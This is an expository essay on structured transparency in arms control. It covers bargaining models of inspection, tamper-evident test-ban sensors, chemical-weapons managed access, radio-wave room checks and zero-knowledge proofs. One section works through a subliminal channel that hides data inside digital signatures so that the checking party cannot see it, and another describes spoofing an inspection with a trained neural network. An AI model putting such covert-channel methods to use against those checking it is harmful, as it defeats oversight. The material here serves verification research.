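# Structured transparency: verifying that no one is building catastrophic weapons without exposing other secrets

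## Why inspection exposes secrets, and what structured transparency proposes

Structured transparency is the practice of arranging a flow of information so that it serves an agreed use and no other. The secret ballot is an old example, because it lets the public learn the true count without revealing how anyone voted. In arms control, the agreed use is verification. A host wants to show that it is keeping a promise, such as a promise that a plant makes fuel only for power stations and not for bombs, and an inspector wants assurance that it is. The exact statement they agree to check is the compliance claim. Access good enough to confirm the claim usually also teaches the inspector much else, some of which would be useful in a war against the host.

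Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel and the United States began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the visit never happened. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it lies in a tunnel network that the campaign also hit.

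If the visit had gone ahead, the inspectors would have had to find the entrance, walk the halls, look at the centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) and account for the material. These steps would have helped verify compliance, but they would also have shown anyone planning to bomb the plant where it is, how deep it lies and which hall matters most. The political scientist Austin Long made this point to American hawks a decade earlier, in Good Authority's *If you really want to bomb Iran, take the deal* (2015). Long argued that continuous surveillance of Iran's centrifuge factories would let the United States build targeting databases on the supply chain Iran would need to recover from a strike. He added that if Iran obstructed inspectors, the pattern of its evasions would also show intelligence agencies where to look.

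None of the reporting on Isfahan shows that inspection records guided the bombs of 2025, but a host can become wary without such proof. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agency's only inspections in the preceding quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remained unaccounted for. Iran's atomic chief wants an approved protocol for inspecting sites under wartime conditions before anyone enters the bombed ones, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (Press TV, 2026). *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that Iran has also cited security concerns and an American reward offer for nuclear information. An outsider cannot tell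 from this whether Iran is protecting its sites from the next raid, hiding uranium, or both. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before 2003 was similarly ambiguous, though Iraq had no weapons left to hide.

A declared site is one that the host has disclosed and placed under agreed checks, which do not apply to undeclared sites. The Isfahan plant fits neither category neatly, because Iran has declared that it exists but the agency cannot say where it is.

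*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) found that governments also worry about inspection exposing their designs and their weakness, not just their targets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" of Soviet missile facilities, then decided that it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors in American plants might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspection because Britain's stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Inspection can do damage even when it informs a friend. France relied on a British guarantee against Germany, so it was one of the countries that Britain least wanted to find out about the shortage.

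### When a deal is possible

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and build a bargaining model around it. In the model, a host can arm, and an inspector can respond with "costly conflict," which includes invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and counter-arming. In each period the two divide a prize worth 1. The host chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and then secretly chooses whether to invest in weapons. If the investment succeeds within the period, both players learn of it immediately. If it fails, the inspector has some chance of detecting the attempt. The model has no false alarms, though Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of them would not change the results much.

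Without an agreement, the host arms and refuses inspection. It refuses because openness would weaken it in a fight, not to hide the arming. Coe and Vaynman prove in the article's appendix that both sides already know the host will arm in this situation.

A deal replaces this with an exchange. The host refrains from arming, and the inspector leaves it a larger share of the prize. Suppose first that the deal includes no inspections, so that detection depends on spies, intercepted communications and satellites. Such a deal can hold if and only if

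δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | what a payoff next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| λ | chance that one period of investment yields the weapon | 0.1 |
| τ | chance that the inspector detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | to be found |
| k | cost to the host of investing for one period | 0.05 |
| S | surplus: what the two sides together gain from a deal, compared with the arming or conflict that would follow its collapse | 0.5 |
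| W | the host's expected value once it has the weapon | W − V = 3 |
| V | the host's expected value if the deal collapses before it has the weapon | |

The inequality comes from comparing the host's two choices, complying and cheating. Let D be what the deal is worth to the host from the next period on. A host that complies expects δD. A host that cheats loses k now and then faces three possible outcomes: it gets the weapon (chance λ, worth W), it fails and the inspector catches it (worth V), or it fails unnoticed and the deal continues (worth D). The most the inspector will leave the host is V + S, because the inspector would do better without a deal than by leaving the host more. Substituting V + S for D and rearranging gives the inequality. Its left side is the reward that a cheat puts at risk, weighted by the chance of losing it, and its right side is the temptation to cheat.

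With the illustrative numbers in the table, which are not Coe and Vaynman's, the temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.22. The left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.5 = 0.045 + 0.405τ, so τ must be at least 0.175/0.405, or about 0.43. This minimum, the transparency requirement, is well short of certainty because a host that gains from the deal can be deterred without being certain of exposure.

The floor changes greatly with the stakes. Halving W − V to 1.5 lowers it to about 0.10, which is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred warheads to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less when the other side openly has a hundred. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.15 increases the floor to 0.75. At λ = 0.2 it would be 1.11, which is impossible for a probability, so even perfect detection would not deter a host that may finish its weapon before the inspector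 can react. Coe and Vaynman avoid this case by assuming that periods are short and that progress within each is modest. That seems right for a uranium programme but less obviously right for weapons that a small team can assemble in weeks.

If spies and satellites cannot reach the floor, the host can open its doors and raise τ. The first condition still applies, with S and V recalculated to allow for the inspector striking a host whose doors are open. There is also a second condition. Write O for what the inspector would expect from a conflict begun while the host is open. Then a deal with inspections also needs

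1 + δO − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

where V is the value of collapse for a host that has closed its doors again. The right side is the value of the whole prize over all periods. The left side adds up what each party could get by walking out. The inspector could attack now, using what it has learned, and get O. The host could shut its doors and start arming openly, which is where the terms in k, λ, W and V come from. (The 1 is the current period's prize, which the two have already divided by the time the host can walk out.) If the two exits are together worth more than the prize, no division of it keeps both parties in. Since O grows as the inspector sees more, this condition puts a ceiling on openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement.

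In the example, the whole prize is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10. Suppose a conflict against a closed host is worth 8.5 to the inspector and 1 to the host. The conflict then destroys 0.5, which matches S. Let W be 4. The second condition becomes 2.12 + 0.9O ≤ 10, so O can be at most about 8.76. The value of a conflict to the inspector can therefore rise by 0.26, or about 3 per cent, before the host is unsafe. Now suppose that spies and satellites alone give τ = 0.10, and that further gains in detection transfer advantage from the host to the inspector at a constant rate.

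| Advantage transferred per unit of extra detection | Lowest τ that deters cheating | Highest τ that is safe for the host | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 | a deal is possible |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.61 | a deal is possible within a narrow band |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.36 | every level of openness fails |

In the last row, any inspection thorough enough to deter the host is also thorough enough to tempt the inspector to attack. Leakage lowers the ceiling. It also raises the floor, because an inspector who could do better by fighting has less to offer the host for complying. The useful change is to the value in the first column, not more goodwill in the negotiations.

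Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit this pattern. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and foreign spies could see it on the slipway. The same governments failed to limit air forces. Airliner factories could also build bombers, so only inspectors could have verified a limit, and Britain refused to admit them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was agreed only after negotiators replaced "anytime, anywhere" inspections with narrower ones that both governments thought they could tolerate.

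I would not lean on these cases too hard, though.

Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials believed at the time. Those beliefs can change for reasons other than the trade-off itself, because politics shapes a host's estimate of what an inspection would leak. Soviet leaders, for example, came to accept inspections partly because they concluded that their generals were protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence rather than military strength.

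### Why some weapons are harder to inspect than others

Two features of a technology strongly affect how much access inspectors need and how much they expose. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military form from its civilian form. If the two look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell compliance from cheating. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is widely used, inspectors see a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty.

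| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian versions | Intercontinental missiles since about 1970: satellites could check the early limits | Large warships and combat aircraft: states watch from outside or confine inspectors to agreed places |
| Hard to tell from civilian versions | Uranium enrichment: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no working limits |

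Uranium enrichment can be inspected without exposing many other secrets. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors must get close, but nuclear plants usually stand apart from the rest of a country's forces, and a visit exposes little about its tanks or aircraft. Anti-satellite weapons are a harder case. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators kept asking to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. Inspecting the spacecraft might have settled such arguments, but it would also have exposed systems that American forces and companies relied on for much else. Artificial intelligence probably poses the same problem, since military and civilian systems can run on the same chips and the evidence of their purpose lies in the software.

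The obstacles these categories describe can change. During the 1960s, the Soviet Union moved its military missiles into hardened silos but still launched space rockets from open pads, which made missile limits easier to check regardless of any improvement in satellites. Better instruments might also make limits on other technologies easier to check.

### Problems with handing information over

Coe and Vaynman mention one way around the trade-off that needs no new instrument. Third-party monitors could go everywhere, see everything, and report only whether the host complied. This satisfies both requirements in principle, but the host must believe that the inspector's spies will not infiltrate the monitors, and the inspector must believe that the monitors will report any cheating they find.

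Appointing someone to guard information creates another party who could misuse it and who knows more than the rest, so somebody then has to watch that party. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020, revised 2024). They credit the name "structured transparency" to Eric Drexler, who has also proposed a security order built on strong defences.

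People turn to third parties because of two more basic problems. The copy problem is that whoever receives information controls what happens to it next. A host that expels an inspector still cannot control how the inspector's photographs are used. The bundling problem is that the fact someone wants to share usually comes attached to others. A driver's licence shows a doorman that its holder is old enough to enter, but it also shows a name, an address and a height. Cutting out the date of birth and showing only that would protect the other details, but it would convince nobody, because those details tie the date to the person.

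*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds an edit problem, which is that whoever holds a record can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. In arms control, this is at least as serious as the other three problems because the host usually holds the records.

Cryptography has two standard remedies for editing. The first is a commitment, a short code that fixes a record without revealing it. The host joins the record to a long random number, puts both through a hash function, which is a public procedure that turns any file into a code of fixed length, and gives the inspector the resulting code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the record, and the host cannot feasibly find a different record that yields the same code. When the host later reveals the record and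 the random number, the inspector repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match.

Iran could in principle have committed to the coordinates of the Isfahan plant in this way. The agency would have held proof of what Iran had declared and when, and a bomber who stole the code could not have learned the location from it. Without the random number, the code would not have protected the location. Iran covers about 1.6 million square kilometres, or some 1.6 trillion one-metre squares, and a fast computer could hash the coordinates of every square in minutes and see which matched.

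The second remedy is a digital signature. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a number from the message, and anyone can check that number with the public key. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. A signature shows who vouched for a message and that nobody has altered it since, while a commitment shows that the record has not changed since a given date. Neither guarantees that the record is true, because a host can commit to a false inventory and sign it.

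### Five properties, and a dog

Trask and colleagues break structured transparency into five properties, which they illustrate with a sealed letter. Another of their examples, a dog that sniffs luggage for explosives, is closer to an inspection. The passenger is the host, the airport is the inspector, and the compliance claim is that the bag contains no explosives.

Input privacy means that someone can process information without seeing it. The bag stays shut, so the handler can run the test without seeing the passenger's letters or medicines. The dog smells everything in the bag, but sitting down is the only way it can report what it smells.

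Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work back from the answer to the private information behind it. A bomb-sniffing dog either sits or doesn't, and nobody can reconstruct the contents of a suitcase from that one bit. The protection weakens if the airport adds a second dog trained on drugs and a third trained on cash, because many narrow answers together can reveal much of what is inside.

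Input verification means checking that the information comes from where it should. The airport needs to know that the bag the dog sniffed is the bag that goes into the hold. A numbered tag and a seal are enough if the passenger cannot move them to another bag.

Output verification means that the recipient can check the processing itself. For example, an airport can hide explosive samples in some bags, without telling the handler which, to test whether a dog detects explosives or just sits when its handler tenses. Passengers also have an interest in this test, because a badly trained dog may flag innocent people.

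Flow governance concerns who can change the arrangement. With an airport sniffer dog, someone decides which smells the dog learns, who hears the result and what happens when the dog signals a find. If the airport can secretly retrain the dog to find foreign currency, it can subject passengers to a search they didn't agree to.

In most ordinary settings, more verification means less privacy. Trask and colleagues' main claim is that newer tools can reduce this tradeoff. An auditor could run an agreed test on data that stays hidden and still confirm that the test ran correctly. In the Coe and Vaynman model, that would raise τ while leaving O almost unchanged, which moves a negotiation from the bottom row of the leakage table towards the top.

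The claim is somewhat weaker when applied to arms control. Trask and colleagues use examples from medical research, smart electricity meters and credit scoring. They say verification is probably unnecessary for the meters because nobody gains from feeding in false data, but a host hiding a weapon would gain a great deal from doing so. They also concede that the copy problem has no true solution, and that general-purpose software for many of these methods did not yet exist when they wrote.

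The tools proposed for inspection supply different properties, and none supplies all five.

| Tool | What it does | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident sensors | reveal interference with an instrument or its data | input verification |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | convince the inspector that a statement about hidden data is true, and reveal nothing more | input privacy, with input and output verification |
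| Physical comparison of warheads | tests whether an item matches a reference without recording its design | input and output privacy |
| Private matching | checks whether an item is on a list when neither side shows its data | input privacy |
| Federated analysis | sends a question to many owners' data and returns one combined answer | input privacy |
| Secure enclaves with remote attestation | isolate a computation from the machine's operator and sign a statement of which program is running | input privacy and output verification |
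| Outside monitoring of data centres, with recomputation | compares physical signals with the host's declaration and reruns a sample of the work | input and output verification |

Output privacy often needs a separate measure. For statistics, this is usually differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to an answer to limit what anyone can infer about a single record.

Technology supplies flow governance less completely than it supplies the other properties. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. It can also divide control, so that no question runs unless all the chosen parties take part. A host and an inspector could each hold such a veto, but they would still have to decide which questions to allow. Trask and colleagues deliberately leave that decision aside, describing their tools as morally agnostic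 and asking "ideal for whom?" of any "ideal" flow of information.

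## Tamper-evident sensors and restricted instruments in existing treaties

Arms control negotiators worked on this problem decades before it had a name. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, rather than seismologists' calculations.

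Washington had already lowered its demand to ten inspections and then to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22*, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin says that his government opposed even one inspection in principle and had named two or three as a basis for agreement, not for bargaining. The Soviet side ended the private talks on 31 January, after ten meetings, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

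In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, proposed extra inspections in a remote region where many Soviet earthquakes occurred. About 38 per cent of the earthquakes were in the Kurile Islands and 35 per cent in Kamchatka, and Wiesner pointed out that these areas held very little of military interest. He proposed keeping Khrushchev's average of three inspections a year for the whole country, adding an average of two for the Kuriles alone, and letting both quotas accumulate over five years. With yearly caps of four and three, the United States could have made seven inspections in a single year. Most of the ambiguous signals came from places with few secrets, so the extra inspections would have revealed little that Moscow wanted to hide.

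The two sides also discussed placing unmanned seismic stations, known as "black boxes," on Soviet soil. Moscow would accept three and Washington wanted seven, though Wiesner thought the stations would add little to what American instruments could already detect. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which then became routine, as the National Security Archive notes.

### A seismometer on the host's soil

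The black box raised a problem that remained after the talks ended. It would send its data from inside the host's territory, so the host could alter the data before they reached the inspector. The host would also want proof that the sealed foreign instrument, transmitting every day, sent nothing except ground motion data.

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on tamper-evident sensors for nearly two decades. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes the hardware. Engineers fit seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a borehole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone who tries to dig out the tube shakes the ground, and the seismometers record it.

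This protects the sensor, but not the data once they leave the hole. Encryption would stop the host from altering the data, but also from reading them. Gustavus Simmons, Sandia's chief cryptographer, wanted messages that the host could read in full but not forge.

With an ordinary cipher, which uses one key for both locking and unlocking, this is impossible to do in real time. A host that has the key can forge messages. A host that gets the key only after each transmission must trust the inspector in the meantime. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how a cipher with two keys removes the difficulty:

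1. The station adds an agreed pattern to each reading, such as 16 zeros after a 48-bit number, and encrypts the result with a secret key.
2. The host, which holds only the decryption key, unlocks the message and checks that it contains the expected data and nothing else.
3. The host forwards the encrypted message, and the inspector unlocks it and looks for the 16 zeros.

A host that forges an encrypted message cannot control what it decrypts to. The chance that the result ends in 16 zero bits is 1 in 65,536, and a longer pattern lowers the chance further. This scheme is an early form of the digital signature.

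In the Sandia design, both sides seal the package before it generates its own secret key. If an official made the key instead, that official's government could later disown an awkward message by saying the official had defected and forged it.

The side that did not build the package may also suspect hidden functions. To address this, the builder can supply several packages and let the other side choose some to dismantle. If the host opens nine out of ten, a single rigged package has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the borehole, and if two are rigged, the host is certain to open at least one. This works only if dismantling a rigged package reveals its hidden functions.

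Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) adds protection against false accusations. An inspector who controlled the only signing key could fabricate evidence of an explosion. Simmons proposed chaining together two or more authentication channels, each contributed by a different party, so that forging data would require all the parties to collude. Each party has to trust only the part it supplied, and an outside arbiter can also rely on the record. Simmons called this a complete technical solution but assumed that the sensor works and that cheats will attack only the data.

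### A secret message inside a signature

In 1978, Simmons found a flaw in a related proposal. The United States was considering shuttling 100 Minuteman missiles among 1,000 silos so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit every silo. The Soviets would want to verify that there were only 100 missiles, but the Americans would want to hide their locations. Under the proposal, a Soviet sensor in each silo would report one signed bit, "missile" or "no missile," through an American facility that checked each message. The flaw was that the signatures themselves could undetectably carry ten more bits, enough to identify the silo (Simmons, 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*).

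The trick is possible because many signature schemes allow more than one valid signature for the same message. The choice among them can then carry information. The scheme that Taher ElGamal published in the 1980s shows how. The signer publishes a prime number p, a base w and a number k = wᵘ (mod p), and keeps u secret. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, computes x = wʳ (mod p), and finds the y that satisfies

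m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

The signature is the pair (x, y). Anyone can check it by confirming that wᵐ = kˣxʸ (mod p), and nobody can feasibly work out r from x. Simmons replaced the random r with a hidden message. A receiver who knows u can rearrange the equation to recover the message.

For example, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 3, so k = 10. The sensor reports "missile," coded as m = 8, and also reveals to Moscow that it is in silo 7 by setting r = 7, which gives x = 17 and y = 19. The Americans confirm that 5⁸ and 10¹⁷ × 17¹⁹ both leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 23, so the signature is valid, and to them it looks as random as any other. Moscow, which built the sensor and knows u, calculates 8 − 3 × 17 = −43, which equals 1 modulo 22, then divides by 19 modulo 22 to get 7, the silo number.

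A cruder version works even if the receiver does not know u. The sensor tries random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature encode the silo number, which takes about a thousand attempts.

Simmons called this a subliminal channel. The first examples hid only a couple of bits, but by 1998 popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred. Anderson's remedy is a deterministic signature method such as RSA, in which the signer has no random number to choose. The United States never adopted the silo scheme.

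### How the test-ban network authenticates data

Technical work on a full test ban continued without a political agreement. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists and other specialists, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley takes this as evidence that joint testing can come before a deal, but notes that the group worked slowly and within an established arms control system.

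The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is running. The network is designed to have 170 seismic stations, 11 underwater sound stations, 60 stations that detect low-frequency sound in the air and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, describe how the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, protects the data. Tamper-resistant hardware at each station holds a private key and signs the output of each sensor. In the newer data format it also signs the whole packet, which for short-period seismic data covers less than ten seconds. The station reports whether anyone has opened its vault. Commands sent to the station are also signed, so an outsider cannot order it to recalibrate itself.

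Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) states that the data centre in Vienna does not use data whose signatures fail verification to detect events. Analysts also compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. A host country that fed a false vibration into the seismometer would get valid signatures on false data, but it would have to explain why stations in other countries had recorded something different.

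An operator at each station generates its key pair. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a course held in April 2026, taught operators to do this and to request certificates, the records that tie a public key to a station. In *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, Crawford and Chadwick describe an unnamed monitoring body, whose sensors closely resemble the CTBTO's, that required several operators to approve a certificate before the system would issue it, so that no one person could control this step.

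According to the same case study, several governments opposed RSA because the same keys could also encrypt messages, and they did not want to be responsible for spreading encryption technology. The organisation instead chose the Digital Signature Algorithm, which leaves room for Simmons's channel because it uses a fresh random number for every signature. The Sandia slides list an elliptic-curve version of that algorithm for the test-ban stations, and it has the same property.

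This probably matters little for a seismometer, because it could leak few secrets and every member state may see its readings. It would matter much more for a sensor inside a missile silo or a weapons plant.

### Managed access and restricted chemical analysers

Human inspectors expose more secrets than sensors do because they cannot choose what they notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with this by giving the host some control over what inspectors see. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member state can request a "challenge" inspection of any facility in another member state, declared or undeclared. The host must provide access and make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, but it may protect sensitive installations and confidential information, according to IDSA (2013), an Indian defence institute.

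Part X of the treaty's verification annex gives the detailed rules for this bargain, called managed access. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the annex as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. It can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it keeps something covered, it must try to show in another way that the object is unrelated to the allegation. For example, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

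The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections, and its policy on confidentiality (2019) calls for the same balance. This gives inspectors no guidance on how to interpret a refusal. The host decides what to cover, and a cover may hide a stealth coating or a nerve agent reactor. Practice has not settled the matter either, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

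The restriction on chemical analysis most resembles a purpose-built instrument. Inspectors use a gas chromatograph to separate a sample into its components and a mass spectrometer to break each component into fragments. Software then compares the pattern of fragment masses with a library. In normal use, a chemist could identify much of the sample, including ingredients that a company wants to keep from competitors. In restricted mode, the software reports only matches with substances on the agreed list.

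That output suits the compliance claim fairly well. The OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the aim of sampling as checking that no undeclared listed chemicals are present. Inspectors can test products, starting materials, waste and wipes from the inside of reactors and pipes.

An OPCW document on sampling and analysis says that some companies require the restricted mode to protect trade secrets, and that this may keep chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. The library may also lack the chemical that a plant is making. Impurities from ordinary production can cause false alarms, which the document ranks as the biggest challenge. An innocent host that asked for the restriction can be hurt by it, because inspectors cannot see the full spectrum that might clear the host.

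A list also ages. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned people in Salisbury in 2018, joined the treaty's schedules only in 2020.

### Checking a room by radio

Signatures and restricted software both depend on trusted electronics. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warn that an adversary can extract secret keys and alter hardware at a scale smaller than a transistor. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, tested a method that needs neither a secret key nor tamper-resistant sensors at the inspected site. The method is meant for stored warheads, which make up about 70 per cent of the world's stockpile and are not covered by any existing agreement.

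The host claims that nothing in a sealed room has moved since the inspector's last visit. A transmitter fills the room with radio waves, which bounce off the walls, the contents and a set of rotating mirrors before they reach a receiver. The pattern received depends on the position of everything in the room. During the visit, the inspector sets the mirrors to many random combinations, records the pattern each one produces and takes the list home. Later, the inspector sends the host a combination from the list. The host has to set the mirrors, measure the pattern and return it within a short time. If something has moved, the pattern no longer matches the inspector's record.

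The host must not learn which combinations are on the list, and the inspector uses each one only once. The inspector can also keep the host busy by sending random combinations whose answers nobody knows. The host cannot tell these from the real tests.

The prototype was a steel shipping container, 6 metres long, that held empty 55-gallon drums and 20 mirrors. Each measurement took about 0.4 seconds, so an hour of recording would supply enough secret tests to run one every hour for a year. Over four weeks, repeated measurements of the same mirror setting stayed clearly more similar to one another than to measurements of different settings. Moving one drum by about a millimetre detectably changed the pattern, and moving it by 7.5 millimetres changed it as much as removing the drum.

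A host could try to cheat by recording the answer for every mirror setting in advance, but there are at least 10¹⁸ usefully different settings. It could also try to simulate the room, but Tobisch and colleagues estimate that the simulation would have to be about a thousand times larger than the biggest such simulations on supercomputers at the time.

Machine learning is the more serious threat. The host controls the room, so it can take its own measurements, train a neural network on them, remove a warhead and use the network's output in place of real measurements from then on. The team's best network could not fool the inspector when the system had 16 to 20 mirrors and the network had about a million examples. The team estimates from the network's learning curve that about 3 million examples, which would take about two weeks to collect, would break a 16-mirror system, and that 11 million,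 which would take about eight weeks, would break a 20-mirror system.

Eight weeks is short for a treaty meant to last for years, but more mirrors would help. The two estimates imply that the number of examples needed grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of mirrors, so something like 28 mirrors might withstand a year of continuous measurement and 42 might withstand ten years. These figures extrapolate far from only two data points, and a better learning algorithm would shorten the times.

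The article tests security only against a cheating host. It does not measure how much a curious inspector could infer about the objects in the room from thousands of radio patterns, which a government storing warheads would want to know before agreeing to the method. The method also cannot show that, when the inspector sealed the door, the drums contained what the host claimed. That requires a separate test of the warhead itself.

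| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who supplies the device | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban seismic station | ground motion | signed readings, open to all member states | commercial makers; the CTBTO certifies the station | that nobody has fed the sensor false vibrations, and that the signing software is honest |
| Managed access | what inspectors see, with sensitive items covered | the inspectors' findings | no device: the host arranges the access | that covered items are irrelevant, and that inspectors keep quiet about what they notice |
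| Restricted chemical analyser | a sample from the plant | matches with listed chemicals | the inspectors bring it | that the list is complete and the software withholds the rest |
| Radio-wave room check | mirror settings chosen by the inspector | a radio pattern that matches or does not | the inspector installs it | that the first visit was sound, the list stayed secret and no model can imitate the room |

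### Why biological weapons have no such system

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no standing verification system, and so no inspectorate or monitoring instruments. *Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC* (Hunger and Zmorzynska, 2011) reports that some countries hesitated to join, or at first declined, because the treaty had no way to check compliance. Its members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would do little to expose cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk, and the negotiations collapsed.

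Part of the explanation is technical. A nuclear test shakes the ground and a nerve agent has a recognisable molecule, so an instrument can detect either one and almost nothing else. A fermenter gives no such signal because, as Daley points out, it can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The treaty allows work with dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, so even a perfect detector that reported only whether anthrax was present would not settle whether a laboratory was breaking the rules. An inspector would need to know how much the laboratory was growing and why, which means looking at its records, research plans and customers, the secrets that companies and biodefence programmes most want to protect.

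Daley cautions that the technology was not the only reason the protocol failed, since ordinary disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls also contributed. Governments accepted inspections of chemical plants even though these have trade secrets too. But chemical negotiators could offer the plants an analyser restricted to listed molecules, and biological negotiators had no equivalent.

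## Zero-knowledge proofs about declarations and computations

Much of what an inspector wants to check is in records, such as a laboratory's growth logs, an army's list of warheads or the files that make up an AI model. A zero-knowledge proof lets the holder of such records convince the inspector that a statement about them is true without revealing anything else. The cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s.

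A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Their owner wants to convince a colour-blind friend that the colours differ without revealing which is red.

1. The friend holds one ball in each hand and shows them to the owner.
2. The friend puts both hands behind their back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls.
3. The friend shows the balls again and asks whether they have changed places.

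If the balls differ in colour, the owner answers correctly every time. If they are the same colour, the owner can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right in each round. The chance of guessing correctly in all twenty rounds is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means an honest host with a true statement convinces the inspector. Soundness means a host with a false statement can convince the inspector only with a small probability, which more rounds can shrink. Zero knowledge means the inspector learns only that the statement is true.

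The twenty answers contain nothing new to the friend, who did the swapping and so knew each correct answer before asking. The friend could have written out the whole conversation alone. Cryptographers prove zero knowledge in much the same way, by showing that the inspector could have produced a convincing fake transcript without the host. Because such fakes are possible, a real transcript will not convince anyone else, which is awkward for an inspector who has to justify a finding to other governments.

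*Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Philippe, Barak and Glaser, adapts such proofs to physical measurements and points out that these guarantees protect only a party that follows the procedure. If the friend swaps the balls in a predictable pattern, a cheating owner can learn the pattern and pass the test. If the host departs from the procedure, it may give away its own secrets.

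### Replacing the conversation with a short file

A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) replaces the dialogue with a short file that anyone can check. It is called an "argument" because its soundness holds only against a host with realistic computing power.

To make a zero-knowledge proof, engineers first translate the rule into equations. Suppose a treaty requires a rail journey between two storage sites to take 72 to 80 hours, and the host wants to prove that the journey time, a hidden whole number t, is in that range. The host writes t − 72 as four binary digits and 80 − t as another four. Each digit b must satisfy b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and each set of four, read as a binary number, must equal its difference. The rule thus becomes ten equations, eight for the digits and two for the differences. If t is 75, the differences are 3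 and 5, or 0011 and 0101. If t is 104, the second difference is −24, which four binary digits cannot represent.

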